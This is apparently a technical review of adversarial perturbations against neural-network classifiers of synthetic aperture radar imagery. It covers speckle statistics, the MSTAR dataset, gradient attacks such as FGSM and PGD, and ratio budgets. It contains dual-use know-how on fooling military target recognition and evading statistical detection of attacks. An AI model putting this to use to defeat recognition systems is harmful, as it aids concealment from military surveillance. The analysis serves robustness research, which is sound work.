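# Speckle-aware and complex-valued adversarial perturbations in synthetic aperture radar imagery

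## How radar images form and what an adversarial perturbation is

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) makes images with microwaves. An aircraft or satellite sends pulses to one side of its path and records the echoes, which a computer combines into an image of the ground. SAR works at night and in bad weather because it supplies its own illumination and its microwaves pass through cloud. Mapping agencies and armed forces use it, and armed forces want software that can identify the vehicle in a small patch of an image. That software is now usually a neural network. Like networks trained on photographs, it can fail when someone makes a small, carefully chosen change to its input. Researchers call such a change an adversarial perturbation.

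Most of the theory of adversarial perturbations developed around photographs, but radar images form differently. Each radar pixel starts as a complex number, with a magnitude and a phase. The image also has a heavy grain called speckle, which roughly multiplies its brightness. Whether a perturbation is small, and whether a radar could have recorded it, depend on how the pixels form.

### From echoes to complex pixels

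A radar measures distance by the delay of an echo, so it can easily separate near objects from far ones. Separating objects along the flight path is harder. The antenna's beam spreads by an angle of about λ/L, the wavelength over the antenna length, so from orbit a practical antenna illuminates a patch several kilometres across, as Meyer explains in *Spaceborne Synthetic Aperture Radar* (2025). Carl Wiley, an engineer at Goodyear Aircraft, found a solution in 1952. As the radar flies past a point on the ground, the distance to that point shrinks and then grows, which shifts the frequency of its echo in a pattern that depends on the point's position along the track. By combining all the echoes recorded during the pass, a processor forms a synthetic aperture, with the resolution of an antenna as long as that stretch of flight.

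The method needs the phase of each echo, meaning the position of the returning wave within its cycle. The receiver therefore compares the signal with both a cosine and a sine at the carrier frequency, and the two outputs become the real and imaginary parts of one complex number (*Multiplicative Noise Removal Using Variable Splitting and Constrained Optimization*, 2009). An echo from distance r has a phase of −4πr/λ, because the wave travels out and back. For any point, the processor can calculate how r changed during the pass, remove the predicted phase from each echo, and add up the results. Echoes from that point reinforce one another, while echoes from elsewhere mostly cancel. In a worked example from the European Space Agency's course slides (ESA, 2021), the raw echo of a single point spans 1,500 samples along the track and 30,000 in range, which focusing gathers into one small spot.

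The output is a single-look complex image. Each pixel is a number z = A·exp(iφ), where A is the amplitude and φ the phase; the intensity is I = A². In *Hiding Local Manipulations on SAR Images*, a study of how a forger might conceal edits, Mandelli, Cannas and colleagues (2024) observe that most SAR products give only the amplitude and omit the phase.

Mandelli and colleagues also write down the standard model of the whole chain, from scene to image, as a linear filter: the Fourier spectrum of the complex image equals the spectrum of the complex scene multiplied by a transfer function H, which is close to zero outside a certain band of frequencies. Two things follow for anyone who wants to judge whether a perturbation is physically possible. A change to the complex image with much energy outside that band is not something the radar could have produced. (The test applies to the complex image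 only, since taking the amplitude is a nonlinear step that spreads the spectrum.) And a new reflector on the ground adds its response w to the complex pixel, giving z + w, but it does not add its amplitude to the old amplitude:

|z + w|² = |z|² + |w|² + 2|z||w| cos Δ

where Δ is the phase difference between the two returns. If they arrive out of step the cosine is negative, and the extra reflector can make the pixel darker.

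### Where speckle comes from

A pixel covers a patch of ground much larger than the wavelength. According to Meyer, each cell in a medium-resolution image, about ten metres on a side, contains thousands of separate scattering events. Moving one scatterer half a wavelength closer to the radar shifts the phase of its echo by a full cycle. In X-band, the frequencies around 10 GHz used by many military and high-resolution radars, half a wavelength is about 1.5 centimetres, so the phase goes through about twenty cycles even across a pixel one foot deep. Nobody knows the scatterers' positions that precisely, so the usual model treats their phases as random, independent and uniformly distributed over a full cycle.

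Write the pixel as the sum of its scatterers,

z = Σ aₖ exp(iφₖ)

with strengths aₖ and phases φₖ. Averaged over all possible arrangements, z is zero, because each term points in every direction equally often. The average of |z|² is not zero: the cross terms drop out and the sum of the aₖ² remains. Call this average R, the reflectivity. By symmetry the real part x and the imaginary part y each have variance R/2 and are uncorrelated. If there are many scatterers and none stands out, the central limit theorem makes both parts Gaussian, with joint density

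p(x, y) = (1/πR) exp(−(x² + y²)/R)

This is a circular Gaussian: its density depends only on the distance from the origin. The other laws are changes of variable. In polar coordinates dx dy becomes A dA dφ, so amplitude and phase together have density (A/πR) exp(−A²/R). The phase φ does not appear in the formula, which means that all phases are equally likely, whatever the amplitude and whatever the reflectivity. Integrating φ out leaves the Rayleigh law for amplitude,

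p(A) = (2A/R) exp(−A²/R)

and substituting I = A² gives the exponential law for intensity,

p(I) = (1/R) exp(−I/R)

| Quantity in one pixel | Law | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real or imaginary part | Gaussian | 0 | 0.71√R |
| Phase | Uniform on the circle | – | – |
| Amplitude, one look | Rayleigh | 0.89√R | 0.46√R |
| Intensity, one look | Exponential | R | R |
| Intensity, L looks | Gamma | R | R/√L |

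An exponential variable has a standard deviation equal to its mean, so the speckle in a single-look intensity image is as large as the signal. Fracastoro, Magli and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning Methods For Synthetic Aperture Radar Image Despeckling*, put the local signal-to-noise ratio at 0 decibels, far below the usual level in optical images. In a perfectly uniform field, about one pixel in ten has less than a tenth of the average intensity, and about one in twenty has more than three times the average.

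Because R only sets the scale of the exponential law, the observed intensity factors into

I = R × n

where n is speckle, a random number with mean one whose distribution does not depend on R. This is the multiplicative model. Transmitting more power does not help, since it raises signal and grain together. Fracastoro and colleagues point out that speckle is strictly speaking not noise at all, because it carries information about the roughness of the surface. It is also repeatable in principle: a radar that flew exactly the same path over an unchanged field would record the same grain again, apart from its own receiver noise.

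Averaging does help. If a processor averages L independent intensity images, or L looks, the speckle follows a Gamma law,

p(n) = (Lᴸ/Γ(L)) nᴸ⁻¹ exp(−Ln)

where Γ is the gamma function. The mean is still one and the variance falls to 1/L, so four looks halve the grain. The corresponding law for amplitude is the Nakagami distribution, which *A speckle filter for Sentinel-1 SAR Ground Range Detected data* (2021) uses to simulate training images and which becomes the Rayleigh law at L = 1. The usual ways of getting extra looks divide up the radar's bandwidth or average neighbouring pixels, and both cost resolution. That is why work on small targets tends to stay with one look.

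Some methods take logarithms, which turns the product into a sum, ln I = ln R + ln n. The spread of ln n is then the same in bright and dark areas. For a single look, its variance is π²/6, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 5.6 decibels. Fracastoro and colleagues warn that this log-speckle has a nonzero mean and, at one look, is far from Gaussian. They add that real speckle is correlated between neighbouring pixels, because radar processors apply a smoothing window to keep strong reflectors from leaking across the image. Speckle drawn independently for every pixel lacks this correlation, although its histogram is correct.

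### Where the model fails

*A Generalized Gaussian Extension to the Rician Distribution for SAR Image Modeling* (Karakuş, Kuruoglu and Achim, 2020) lists six assumptions behind the Rayleigh law. The scatterers must be numerous and independent of one another. Their phases must be uniformly distributed and independent of their amplitudes. Each scatterer must be small compared with the scene, and none may dominate.

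Vehicles break the last of these all over. Two or three flat surfaces that meet at right angles form a corner that sends a large share of the energy straight back to the radar. Such a scattering centre contributes a fixed complex number c, and the pixel becomes c plus ordinary speckle. Its amplitude then follows the Rician law,

p(A) = (2A/R) exp(−(A² + |c|²)/R) I₀(2A|c|/R)

where R now stands for the mean intensity of the speckle part alone and I₀ is a modified Bessel function. To see how much this changes, suppose the scattering centre returns a hundred times the intensity of the speckle around it. The amplitude then varies by about 7% of its mean, against 52% for pure speckle, and the phase stays within a few degrees of the phase of c. For such a pixel the picture of a reflectivity multiplied by a wildly varying random factor is simply wrong.

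Fine resolution causes a second problem. Smaller cells hold fewer scatterers, and *Target detection in synthetic aperture radar imagery* (2018), a survey, notes that the central limit theorem may then no longer apply. Karakuş and colleagues go further, arguing that Gaussian and Rayleigh models do not fit the real statistics in most cases, which is why the literature contains so many heavier-tailed alternatives. For a high-resolution image of a vehicle on grass, this suggests that the speckle law is a usable first approximation for the clutter (the return from the background) but a poor one for the vehicle. An attacker who wants to pass off changes as a different draw of speckle therefore has a decent model for the area around the target, but not for the target itself.

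### What phase can and cannot carry

The phase of a single speckle pixel is close to useless. As the derivation above shows, its distribution is uniform for every value of R, so it gives no information about how bright the ground is. *Non-Common Band SAR Interferometry via Compressive Sensing* (2020) splits the phase into a part proportional to the distance and a part from the scattering. Neither part can be recovered from a single image, because the first wraps around every half wavelength and the second depends on the unknown arrangement of scatterers.

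A second image changes this. If a radar passes again on a slightly different track and the ground has not changed, the scattering part is nearly the same in both images. Multiplying one pixel by the complex conjugate of the other cancels it and leaves a phase that depends on the difference in distance. This is interferometry, and it yields terrain height and small ground movements. How well the cancellation works is measurable as coherence,

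ρ = |E[z₁z₂*]| / √(E|z₁|² · E|z₂|²)

where the star marks the complex conjugate and E an average, in practice over a small window. Two passes over an undisturbed car park have a coherence near one. Two passes over a choppy lake have a coherence near zero, even if both images have the same average brightness. *Beyond Backscatter* (2026) makes the general point that no direct formula links coherence to intensity. Phase differences between polarisation channels are informative in a similar way; they help, for example, to estimate the thickness of thin sea ice.

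With one image in one channel, the only phase information left is in the relations between pixels. *Radar Interferometry using Two Images with Different Resolutions* (2018) treats the phase of each pixel as an independent uniform variable, which is convenient and roughly right for clutter. It cannot be right for a bright scattering centre, because the radar's filter spreads the point's response over several pixels and fixes their phases relative to one another. The phase difference between two scattering centres on the same vehicle depends on their spacing in range to a fraction of a wavelength, though it repeats every half wavelength and changes quickly with viewing angle. The phase of a target therefore contains some information about its structure, but whether a classifier such as a complex-valued network can use it is an empirical question.

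### MSTAR and its preprocessing

Nearly all work on attacking SAR classifiers uses the MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition) dataset. DARPA and the US Air Force Research Laboratory funded the programme that produced it in the 1990s. An airborne X-band radar from Sandia National Laboratories imaged parked military vehicles from all sides, at roughly one-degree steps, with a resolution of one foot. *Scattering Model Guided Adversarial Examples for SAR Target Recognition* (Peng, Peng and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual form of the dataset, in which each image, or chip, is 128 by 128 pixels and contains one vehicle. The ten classes are the tanks T62 and T72, the armoured carriers BMP2, BRDM2, BTR60 and BTR70, the 2S1 artillery vehicle, the ZSU-23-4 anti-aircraft vehicle, the ZIL131 truck and the D7 bulldozer.

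Under the standard protocol, networks train on chips taken at a depression angle (the radar's viewing angle below horizontal) of 17° and are tested on chips taken at 15°. Two versions of this split are in use. Peng and colleagues use 2,747 training and 2,425 test chips, with one physical vehicle per class. The larger version has 3,671 training and 3,203 test chips and, according to *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* (2026), includes three variants each of the BMP2 and the T72. Accuracy figures from the two versions are not strictly comparable.

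A difference of two degrees is small and the vehicles and fields are largely the same, so the test is easy. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) reports 99.1% accuracy with a current network on the larger version. Shaya then blanked out the central 96 by 96 pixels of every chip in both training and testing, leaving only a frame of clutter 16 pixels wide. Accuracy was still 73.3%, compared with 10% for guessing. Blanking out the clutter instead gave 98.5%. The vehicle is thus sufficient for a high score, but a network trained on whole chips does not have to rely on it. Shaya cites an earlier experiment by Belloni and colleagues in which removing the clutter from the test images cut a trained classifier's accuracy from 98% to 33%, almost as much as masking the target did. These results matter for interpreting high fooling rates on MSTAR, because an attack that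 disturbs only the grass may be exploiting a quirk of the dataset.

The MSTAR files contain phase, but most classifiers never receive it. As is common, Peng and colleagues keep only the amplitude, scale each chip to the range from 0 to 1, crop it to 88 by 88 pixels, and feed it in as a greyscale image. Shaya first takes the logarithm of the amplitude, then clips the extremes by stretching the contrast between the 1st and 99th percentiles, and copies the grey image into three channels to suit a network pretrained on colour photographs. These choices determine the unit in which an attack is measured. Adding 0.05 to a pixel adds a set amount of amplitude on a linear scale, but multiplies the amplitude by a set factor on a logarithmic scale. If the scaling divides by the brightest pixel in the chip, one new bright spot also darkens everything else.

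### Adversarial examples, norms and gradient attacks

Let F be a classifier, x an input image and y its correct label. An adversarial example is an image x + δ for which F gives an answer other than y, although δ is small:

F(x + δ) ≠ y, with D(x, x + δ) ≤ ε

D is a measure of the size of the change, and ε is the perturbation budget. The fooling rate is the share of test images that the classifier gets wrong after the attack, so it depends on which images are counted. Peng and colleagues, for example, use 1,000 chips that all eight of their networks classified correctly beforehand, so the attack caused every error.

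Researchers mostly measure the size of a perturbation with three norms. The L0 norm is the number of pixels that change. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, or Euclidean distance. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel. A perturbation can be large by one norm and small by another. For an 88 by 88 chip with pixel values from 0 to 1, shifting every pixel by 8/255, a common budget for photographs, gives an L∞ norm of 0.03, an L2 norm of about 2.8 and an L0 norm of 7,744. Changing a single pixel by 0.5 instead gives an L∞ norm of 0.5, an L2 norm of 0.5 and an L0 norm of 1.

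To find a harmful δ within the budget, an attacker can use the same tool that trained the network. Training computes the gradient of a loss, a number that is high when the network is wrong, with respect to the network's weights, and adjusts the weights to lower it. The attacker holds the weights fixed, computes the gradient g of the loss with respect to the pixels, and moves the pixels to raise it. For small changes the loss grows by about g·δ, the sum over all pixels of gradient times change. If no pixel may move by more than ε, the best choice is to move each one by the full ε in the direction of its own gradient:

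x′ = x + ε · sign(g)

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) shifts each pixel by ε in the direction that increases the loss. To first order, the loss rises by ε times the sum of the absolute gradients, so thousands of negligible changes can add up to a large effect. Under an L2 budget, the best single step is ε·g/‖g‖₂, where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. This step puts most of the change where the gradient is largest.

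One step relies on the loss being nearly linear over the whole distance, and often it is not. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(gₜ))

α is the step size, and Π is the projection that brings the result back inside the budget. For L∞, this means clipping each pixel's total change to the interval from −ε to ε, then clipping the image to the valid range. For L2, it means shrinking δ whenever its length exceeds ε. The procedure also works on networks other than classifiers. *A Tunable Despeckling Neural Network Stabilized via Diffusion Equation* (Ran, Guo and colleagues, 2024) applies both versions to networks that remove speckle, using the distance between the network's output and the clean image as the loss. DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack instead look for the smallest δ that causes an error, and other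 attacks change only a handful of pixels.

All gradient attacks need g, and computing g requires access to the network's internals. An attack with this access is called a white-box attack. Black-box attackers lack it, so they commonly compute the perturbation on a surrogate model, a network they have trained themselves for a similar task. The perturbation often transfers to the target network to some degree, because networks trained on similar data tend to make similar errors. A surrogate trained on radar amplitude images may be a poor substitute for a target network that takes complex data.

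Peng and colleagues distinguish digital attacks, which feed the altered image directly to the network, from physical attacks, which must still work after the victim's own radar forms the image. FGSM and PGD, as given here, are digital. They require the attacker to edit the finished, normalised image, and their formulas have no terms for echoes, phase or speckle.

### What the budget is for

With photographs, ε is meant to keep the perturbation hidden and to keep the image's correct label from changing. Papers usually mention the first purpose; Peng and colleagues, for example, introduce D as the guarantee that the perturbation stays imperceptible. The second is implicit in the definition, which compares the classifier's answer for x + δ with y, the correct label of the original x. A mismatch is an error only if y is still correct after the change. An attacker who could alter every pixel without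 limit could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog, and a classifier that then answered "dog" would be right.

Keeping a perturbation unnoticeable to a person and preserving the image's true label are separate requirements, but a small L∞ budget on a photograph meets both, so there has been little need to distinguish them. Rotating a photograph of a cat by twenty degrees is an obvious change, but the photograph still shows a cat. The two requirements differ more for radar, even before considering the problems that multiplicative speckle causes for pixel norms. Few people can identify a vehicle from its SAR image by eye, so "a person would not notice" is a weak standard, and an automated system may have no person looking at all. The label describes what was on the ground when the radar flew past. A perturbation preserves the label if that vehicle, on that ground, could plausibly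 have produced the altered image.

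## Optical attacks applied to radar amplitude images

The first attacks on SAR classifiers used FGSM, PGD and related methods unchanged. Researchers scaled amplitude chips to between 0 and 1, as they would greyscale photographs, and added a perturbation to the pixels. These attacks work very well against networks, but it is less clear what we can learn from them about radar, because the same additive budget is very large in one part of a radar image and negligible in another.

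### The first studies

In *Adversarial attacks on deep-learning-based SAR image target recognition*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) called it an open question whether radar classifiers had adversarial examples. They ran three attack algorithms against three standard networks on public radar images, in white-box and black-box settings, and concluded that the networks were "potentially vulnerable". According to *Fast sparse adversarial attack for synthetic aperture radar target recognition* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2024), the attacks included FGSM and the basic iterative method, which repeats the FGSM step much as PGD does.

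*Adversarial Examples for CNN-Based SAR Image Classification* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2021) tested white-box attacks under an L∞ budget on VGG, ResNet, DenseNet, GoogLeNet and Inception networks, using MSTAR and a set of satellite radar images called SENSAR. Success rates were high, and some network structures were more vulnerable than others. The attacks were untargeted, meaning that any wrong label counted as a success, but images of one class tended to be misclassified into the same few classes. Li and colleagues called this attack selectivity and explained it by where the original images lie in the network's feature space relative to the boundaries with other classes.

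The later *An Empirical Study of Fully Black-Box and Universal Adversarial Attack* (2022) found a similar result for universal perturbations, where the attacker adds one fixed pattern to every image. Most attacked D7 bulldozers were classified as ZIL131 trucks, ZSU-23-4 anti-aircraft vehicles or T62 tanks, while other classes had their own typical errors. Universal perturbations of photographs, against classifiers with 1,000 categories, tend to push everything into a single dominant class. The clustering probably has more to do with the geometry of the decision boundaries than with radar. An untargeted attack raises the loss through a small change, so it usually crosses a nearby boundary, and MSTAR has only nine wrong classes. The clustering still matters to users, because mistaking a bulldozer for a truck is a much smaller error than mistaking it for an anti-aircraft gun.

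The review *Intelligent Radar Image Recognition Countermeasures* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) places the work of Li and colleagues among studies that tested optical methods while "ignoring the characteristics of radar images". Later studies still measured perturbations as if they were changes to photographs. Of the 14 attacks on two-dimensional radar images that the review tabulates, 13 use an L0, L2 or L∞ norm, and 13 use the MSTAR dataset.

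### How little it takes

More recent figures show that the budget can be small. *Semantic Smoothing via Novel View Synthesis for Robust SAR Image Classification* (Brignac, Tian and colleagues, 2026) used an undefended classifier and 500 MSTAR chips, 50 from each class.

| Budget ε (L∞) | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| 0.001 | 57.6% | 44.0% |
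| 0.002 | 18.2% | 7.1% |
| 0.005 | 0.2% | 0.0% |

The grey levels of an ordinary 8-bit image are 0.004 apart on a scale from 0 to 1, so saving the attacked image in that format would round away the smallest perturbation in the table.

Brignac and colleagues also tested a defence called randomised smoothing, which adds random Gaussian noise to many copies of the image, classifies each copy and takes a majority vote. On unattacked chips, the vote was right 99.5% of the time when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.002. An FGSM perturbation at ε = 0.002 has the same root-mean-square size as that noise, but it cut the undefended classifier's accuracy to 18%. The direction of the change therefore matters far more than its size, as the theory of gradient attacks predicts. But when the noise rose to 0.01, the vote was right on only 28.9% of the unattacked chips. A classifier this sensitive to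 additive noise is easy to attack, and part of the fooling rate at larger budgets may reflect that general sensitivity.

Many studies use a much larger budget. In *ARMOR*, Wickramasinghe, Ye and colleagues (2026) compress SAR classifiers to fit small hardware, such as a satellite might carry, and train them against PGD at ε = 8/255, or 0.031. They justify this budget by its wide use in adversarial robustness research, where it "balances imperceptibility to humans" against the need for a demanding test. It is six times the budget at which Brignac and colleagues' classifier got every chip wrong.

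### What 8/255 does to a radar pixel

Radar engineers compare brightness in decibels. A change in amplitude from A to A′ is 20·log₁₀(A′/A) decibels, so doubling the amplitude adds 6 dB. The table below shows the effect of two additive budgets on pixels of different amplitudes, on a linear scale where the brightest pixel in the chip is 1.

| Pixel | Amplitude | +8/255 | −8/255 | +0.005 | −0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
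| Radar shadow | 0.005 | +17.2 dB | Clipped to zero | +6.0 dB | Zero |
| Clutter | 0.03 | +6.2 dB | Clipped to zero | +1.3 dB | −1.6 dB |
| Weak part of target | 0.2 | +1.3 dB | −1.5 dB | +0.2 dB | −0.2 dB |
| Scattering centre | 0.8 | +0.3 dB | −0.3 dB | +0.05 dB | −0.05 dB |

With ε = 8/255, the attacker can erase a clutter pixel or double its amplitude, which quadruples its intensity. The same ε changes a bright pixel on the vehicle by 4%.

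A radar could easily have recorded any one of the clutter pixels brightened by 6.2 dB, since the natural spread of single-look speckle is 5.6 dB. The darkened pixels are harder to explain. If the clutter follows a Rayleigh distribution with a mean amplitude of 0.03, about 58% of its pixels lie below 8/255, and any of these that the attack darkens end at exactly zero. If the gradient is negative for half of them, 29% of the clutter becomes black. Only about 0.3% of the pixels would round to zero in a genuine 8-bit image of the same field, so a defender could detect the attack with a histogram.

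An additive attack's budget is too large in the grass but too small on the vehicle. A scattering centre with a hundred times the intensity of the surrounding speckle varies by about 7% in amplitude even without an attack, more than the 4% that the attacker may use on a pixel with a value of 0.8.

These figures hold for a linear scale. On a logarithmic scale that maps 40 dB onto the interval from 0 to 1, a budget of 8/255 allows a change of 1.3 dB at every pixel. Two studies that both report results at 8/255 can therefore have tested quite different attacks. A budget stated as a ratio would at least keep its meaning when the image is rescaled.

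### Visibility

Small perturbation budgets are usually defended on the grounds that nobody would notice the change, but in radar images this depends on the display. On a linear display, doubling a clutter pixel of 0.03 raises its grey level from 8 to 16 out of 255, and both levels look black on most screens. Linear displays suit radar images poorly, though, because a few bright points leave everything else dark. On a logarithmic display covering 40 dB, the same perturbation raises the pixel from grey level 61 to 100, and the pixels that the attack clipped to zero appear as black dots all over the field.

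People find SAR images hard to interpret, and researchers have drawn different conclusions from this. Ye, Kannan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Uncertainty-Aware SAR ATR* that it makes the bright spots from reflectors attached to a vehicle imperceptible. Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025), who studied simulated reflectors in *SAIPAS*, infer that the victim probably relies on software, so the attacker has less need to be subtle.

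The second inference seems sounder. Someone who cannot tell a T62 from a T72 may still see that a field is full of black dots. If only software examines the image, automated checks on its statistics matter more, and a pixel norm does not measure how well a perturbation would pass them.

### Structural similarity

Some studies add a second measure, the structural similarity index (SSIM), which engineers developed to judge the quality of photographs. It compares two images x and x̃ by their means μ, standard deviations σ and covariance σₓₓ̃:

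SSIM = [(2μₓμₓ̃ + C₁)(2σₓₓ̃ + C₂)] / [(μₓ² + μₓ̃² + C₁)(σₓ² + σₓ̃² + C₂)]

C₁ and C₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero. Identical images score 1. The first factors in the numerator and denominator together compare average brightness. The second factors compare the pattern of light and dark, and their ratio is close to zero if the patterns are unrelated.

Wan and colleagues use SSIM to score concealment, but it is a weak measure because it barely distinguishes changing a few pixels from changing all of them. They compared five attacks that change few pixels, each against five networks, and all 25 scores fell between 0.980 and 0.990. Their own attack, which uses a trained generator network to choose the positions and sizes of the changes, altered fewer than eight of the 16,384 pixels in a chip. In one comparison, it beat the best competitor by 0.0004. When they removed the part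 of the training objective that keeps the number of altered pixels low, the attack changed every pixel, and SSIM was only slightly lower.

A worse problem is that a second genuine radar image of the same field can have a much lower SSIM than an image with a few edited pixels, which scores nearly 1. Two genuine images of a uniform field with independent speckle have the same mean and standard deviation but zero covariance, so their SSIM is about zero if the constants are negligible. With the constants that image-processing software commonly uses for a scale from 0 to 1 (C₁ = 0.0001 and C₂ = 0.0009), clutter with a mean amplitude of 0.03 scores about 0.65, but only because C₂ is larger than the clutter's variance.

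Lemeire and colleagues make the general objection that neither an L-norm nor SSIM guarantees that an image obeys the physics of SAR imaging. Both measures compare the altered image with one particular recording, without accounting for the radar's filter, the law of speckle or the way returns add as complex numbers. In *Physics-oriented adversarial attacks on SAR image target recognition*, Cui, Guo and colleagues trace the difference between radar and optical images to how they are formed, since radar follows a set of imaging equations rather than the "what you see is what you get" of optics.

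### Who could edit the pixels?

A separate objection is that an attacker must get between the radar's processor and the classifier to add a chosen number to every pixel. *Realistic Scatterer Based Adversarial Attacks on SAR Image Classifiers* (2023) considers an adversary on the ground who wants to protect a vehicle from recognition, and rejects pixel edits because such a person could hardly break into the SAR system. Ye and colleagues call such edits "hardly feasible" for the same reason. In *A Survey of Adversarial Attacks on SAR Target Recognition*, Ruan, Cui and colleagues (2024) extend the criticism to the whole field, arguing that existing methods remain digital because they work on the two-dimensional image, even when they borrow from scattering theory.

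The objection is right about a tank crew but less convincing about an intruder in a ground station or an imagery supplier who tampers with files before delivery, since both have exactly the access that FGSM requires. However, these attackers could also replace the vehicle in the image with a different one or remove it altogether, so they have no reason to stop at 8/255 unless a larger edit would fail some check. Their limit depends on what the victim inspects, which might be a file signature, the image's appearance to a human, or its speckle statistics.

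The better argument for norm balls (the set of all images within distance ε of the original) treats them as a stress test, without a story about who the attacker is. Wickramasinghe and colleagues define robustness as accuracy under PGD at a stated budget. Anyone can repeat such a test cheaply on any network. It also fits into training. Adversarial training chooses the network's weights θ to minimise the loss after the worst perturbation in the ball:

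min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(F(x + δ), y) ]

where L is the loss. The inner maximisation runs for every training image, so it has to be fast, and a few PGD steps are much faster than simulating a radar. If a classifier gave the right answer everywhere in the ball, it would also withstand every real change small enough to fit inside it.

That guarantee has two gaps. First, PGD does not test every perturbation in the ball, so surviving it is evidence of robustness but not proof. Second, many real changes lie outside the ball. A piece of bent metal can act as a new reflector and raise one pixel by 0.5, which is about 16 times an L∞ budget of 8/255. The ball also contains a great many images that no radar would record. Accuracy inside it is a fair way to compare two networks with the same preprocessing, but a poor estimate of how often an opponent in the field would succeed.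 However, Lemeire and colleagues note that no one has yet demonstrated a physical attack in flight against a real SAR system.

### Attacks confined to one region

A cheap way to make an additive attack look more physical is to keep it on the vehicle. The attacker makes a mask M, equal to 1 inside the chosen region and 0 elsewhere, and multiplies the perturbation by it:

x′ = x + ε · M · sign(g)

Wan and colleagues describe several attacks of this type, which differ mainly in how they find the mask. One uses Gabor filters to separate the target from its surroundings by texture. Another picks the brightness threshold that best divides the pixels into two groups. A third looks for a small number of pixels within the target.

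In *An Empirical Study Towards SAR Adversarial Examples* (2022), perturbations confined to a region so as to match the target's scattering energy evaded existing detectors of adversarial examples, but fooled the classifier less often. Confining the perturbation can also help in practice. Du, Bi and colleagues point out in *ULAN* that attacks easily fail when the victim's network does not receive the whole perturbation, for example because the victim crops the chip differently. They train a generator to put a universal perturbation on the parts of the target that contribute most to the classifier's decision, and any sensible crop will include those parts.

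Masking does not make the change physically realisable. Gao and colleagues object that these attacks ignore the relation between the altered pixels and the radar signal. Wan and colleagues argue that an attacker could produce their eight-pixel perturbation by placing absorbing or strongly reflecting material around the target. But the radar's filter spreads the response of even a tiny reflector over several pixels in a fixed pattern, so eight independently chosen pixel values do not correspond to eight pieces of material.

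If the attacker must prepare the perturbation on a surrogate model, the vehicle is also the worst place to put it. In *Transferability Analysis of Adversarial Examples in CNN-based SAR Image Classification*, Kim, Han and colleagues (2025) used published segmentation masks to divide MSTAR chips into target, shadow and background. (They call the background "speckle", although speckle affects the vehicle too.) They computed FGSM, PGD, DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner perturbations on a VGG16 surrogate, with ε = 8/255 for the first two. From each class, they took 100 perturbed chips that fooled the surrogate and tested them on seven other networks, including AlexNet, ResNet50 and DenseNet.

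| Region perturbed | Average share of chips that also fooled the other networks |
|---|---|
| Clutter | 33.3% |
| Shadow | 8.6% |
| Target | 4.9% |

Perturbing target and shadow together transferred better than perturbing either alone. Allowing FGSM and PGD to perturb the whole image instead of only the target raised their transfer rate by 61 percentage points. For DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner, which search for the smallest perturbation that succeeds, the difference was about 2 points.

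Kim and colleagues conclude that perturbations on the target overfit, because the target holds the most information about the class and each network uses that information differently, so a perturbation tuned to the surrogate has little effect on another network. They may be right, but the attacks on the different regions were very unequal. Under an L∞ budget every pixel may change by up to ε, so a larger region permits a larger total change. If the vehicle covers 600 pixels and the clutter 14,000, the clutter perturbation can be almost five times as large by the L2 norm. It is also much larger relative to the original pixel values, since the same ε that doubles a clutter pixel barely changes a bright point on the vehicle. The shadow and target are closer in area, and perturbations on the shadow, the darker of the two, transferred better, as the decibel figures would suggest.

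A third explanation is that all eight networks learned the same quirks of the MSTAR fields, so a perturbation that disturbs those quirks fools all of them. Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *SRAW-Attack*, find that SAR classifiers tend to rely too much on the background, and Shaya's network reached 73% accuracy from a frame of clutter with no vehicle in it. Repeating the experiment with equal L2 norms, or with equal changes in decibels, would show how much of the 33% is due to the size of the attack. Repeating it on networks trained without the background would test the third explanation.

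The shadow result is the hardest to apply physically. A radar shadow is dark because the vehicle blocks the beam, so a reflector placed on the ground there receives almost no signal to send back. To brighten those pixels, an attacker would need a transmitter or an object tall enough to rise into the beam.

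## Limits on perturbations derived from speckle statistics

An additive budget lets an attacker double the amplitude of a clutter pixel but change a bright scattering centre by only 4%. Speckle statistics suggest three more suitable kinds of budget. Speckle multiplies brightness, so a budget could limit the ratio of altered to original brightness. It also follows a known law, so a budget could require the altered pixels to pass a statistical test. A third kind would let the attacker change only the speckle. No published attack on a SAR classifier appears to use an explicit budget of any of these kinds, although several works come close. The speckle laws are well established, but apparently nobody has tested the attack formulas and worked numbers calculated from them on a classifier.

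### Ratio budgets

Let x be the amplitude of a pixel. A ratio budget allows

x′ = x·m, with |ln m| ≤ ε

Taking logarithms gives ln x′ = ln x + ln m, so a ratio budget is simply an L∞ budget on the logarithm of the image. An attacker can run PGD on ln x and exponentiate the result. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to ln x is x·g, where g is the gradient with respect to x. Amplitudes are positive, so the signs are the same as before, and the best single step is

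x′ = x · exp(ε · sign(g))

To first order, the loss now increases by ε times the sum of x|g|, compared with ε times the sum of |g| for FGSM. Each pixel's gradient magnitude is weighted by its amplitude, which shifts much of the attack from the grass to the vehicle. No pixel can become black, so the attack does not produce the black dots that an additive attack leaves across a field.

How large should ε be? The natural comparison is with the spread of speckle in decibels, which follows from the gamma law. For speckle n at L looks and any power t,

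E[nᵗ] = Γ(L + t) / (Γ(L)·Lᵗ)

Since nᵗ = exp(t·ln n), the logarithm of this expression generates the statistics of ln n. Its first derivative at t = 0 is the mean and its second derivative is the variance:

E[ln n] = ψ(L) − ln L, Var[ln n] = ψ′(L)

ψ is the digamma function, the derivative of ln Γ, and ψ′ is the trigamma function. *SAR Image Despeckling by Deep Neural Networks* (2020) gives the same two formulas. Since ψ′(1) = π²/6 ≈ 1.645 and ψ′(L + 1) = ψ′(L) − 1/L², the value at four looks is ψ′(4) ≈ 1.645 − 1 − 1/4 − 1/9 ≈ 0.284. The square roots of ψ′(1) and ψ′(4) are about 1.283 and 0.533. One unit of natural logarithm in intensity is 10/ln 10 ≈ 4.34 dB.

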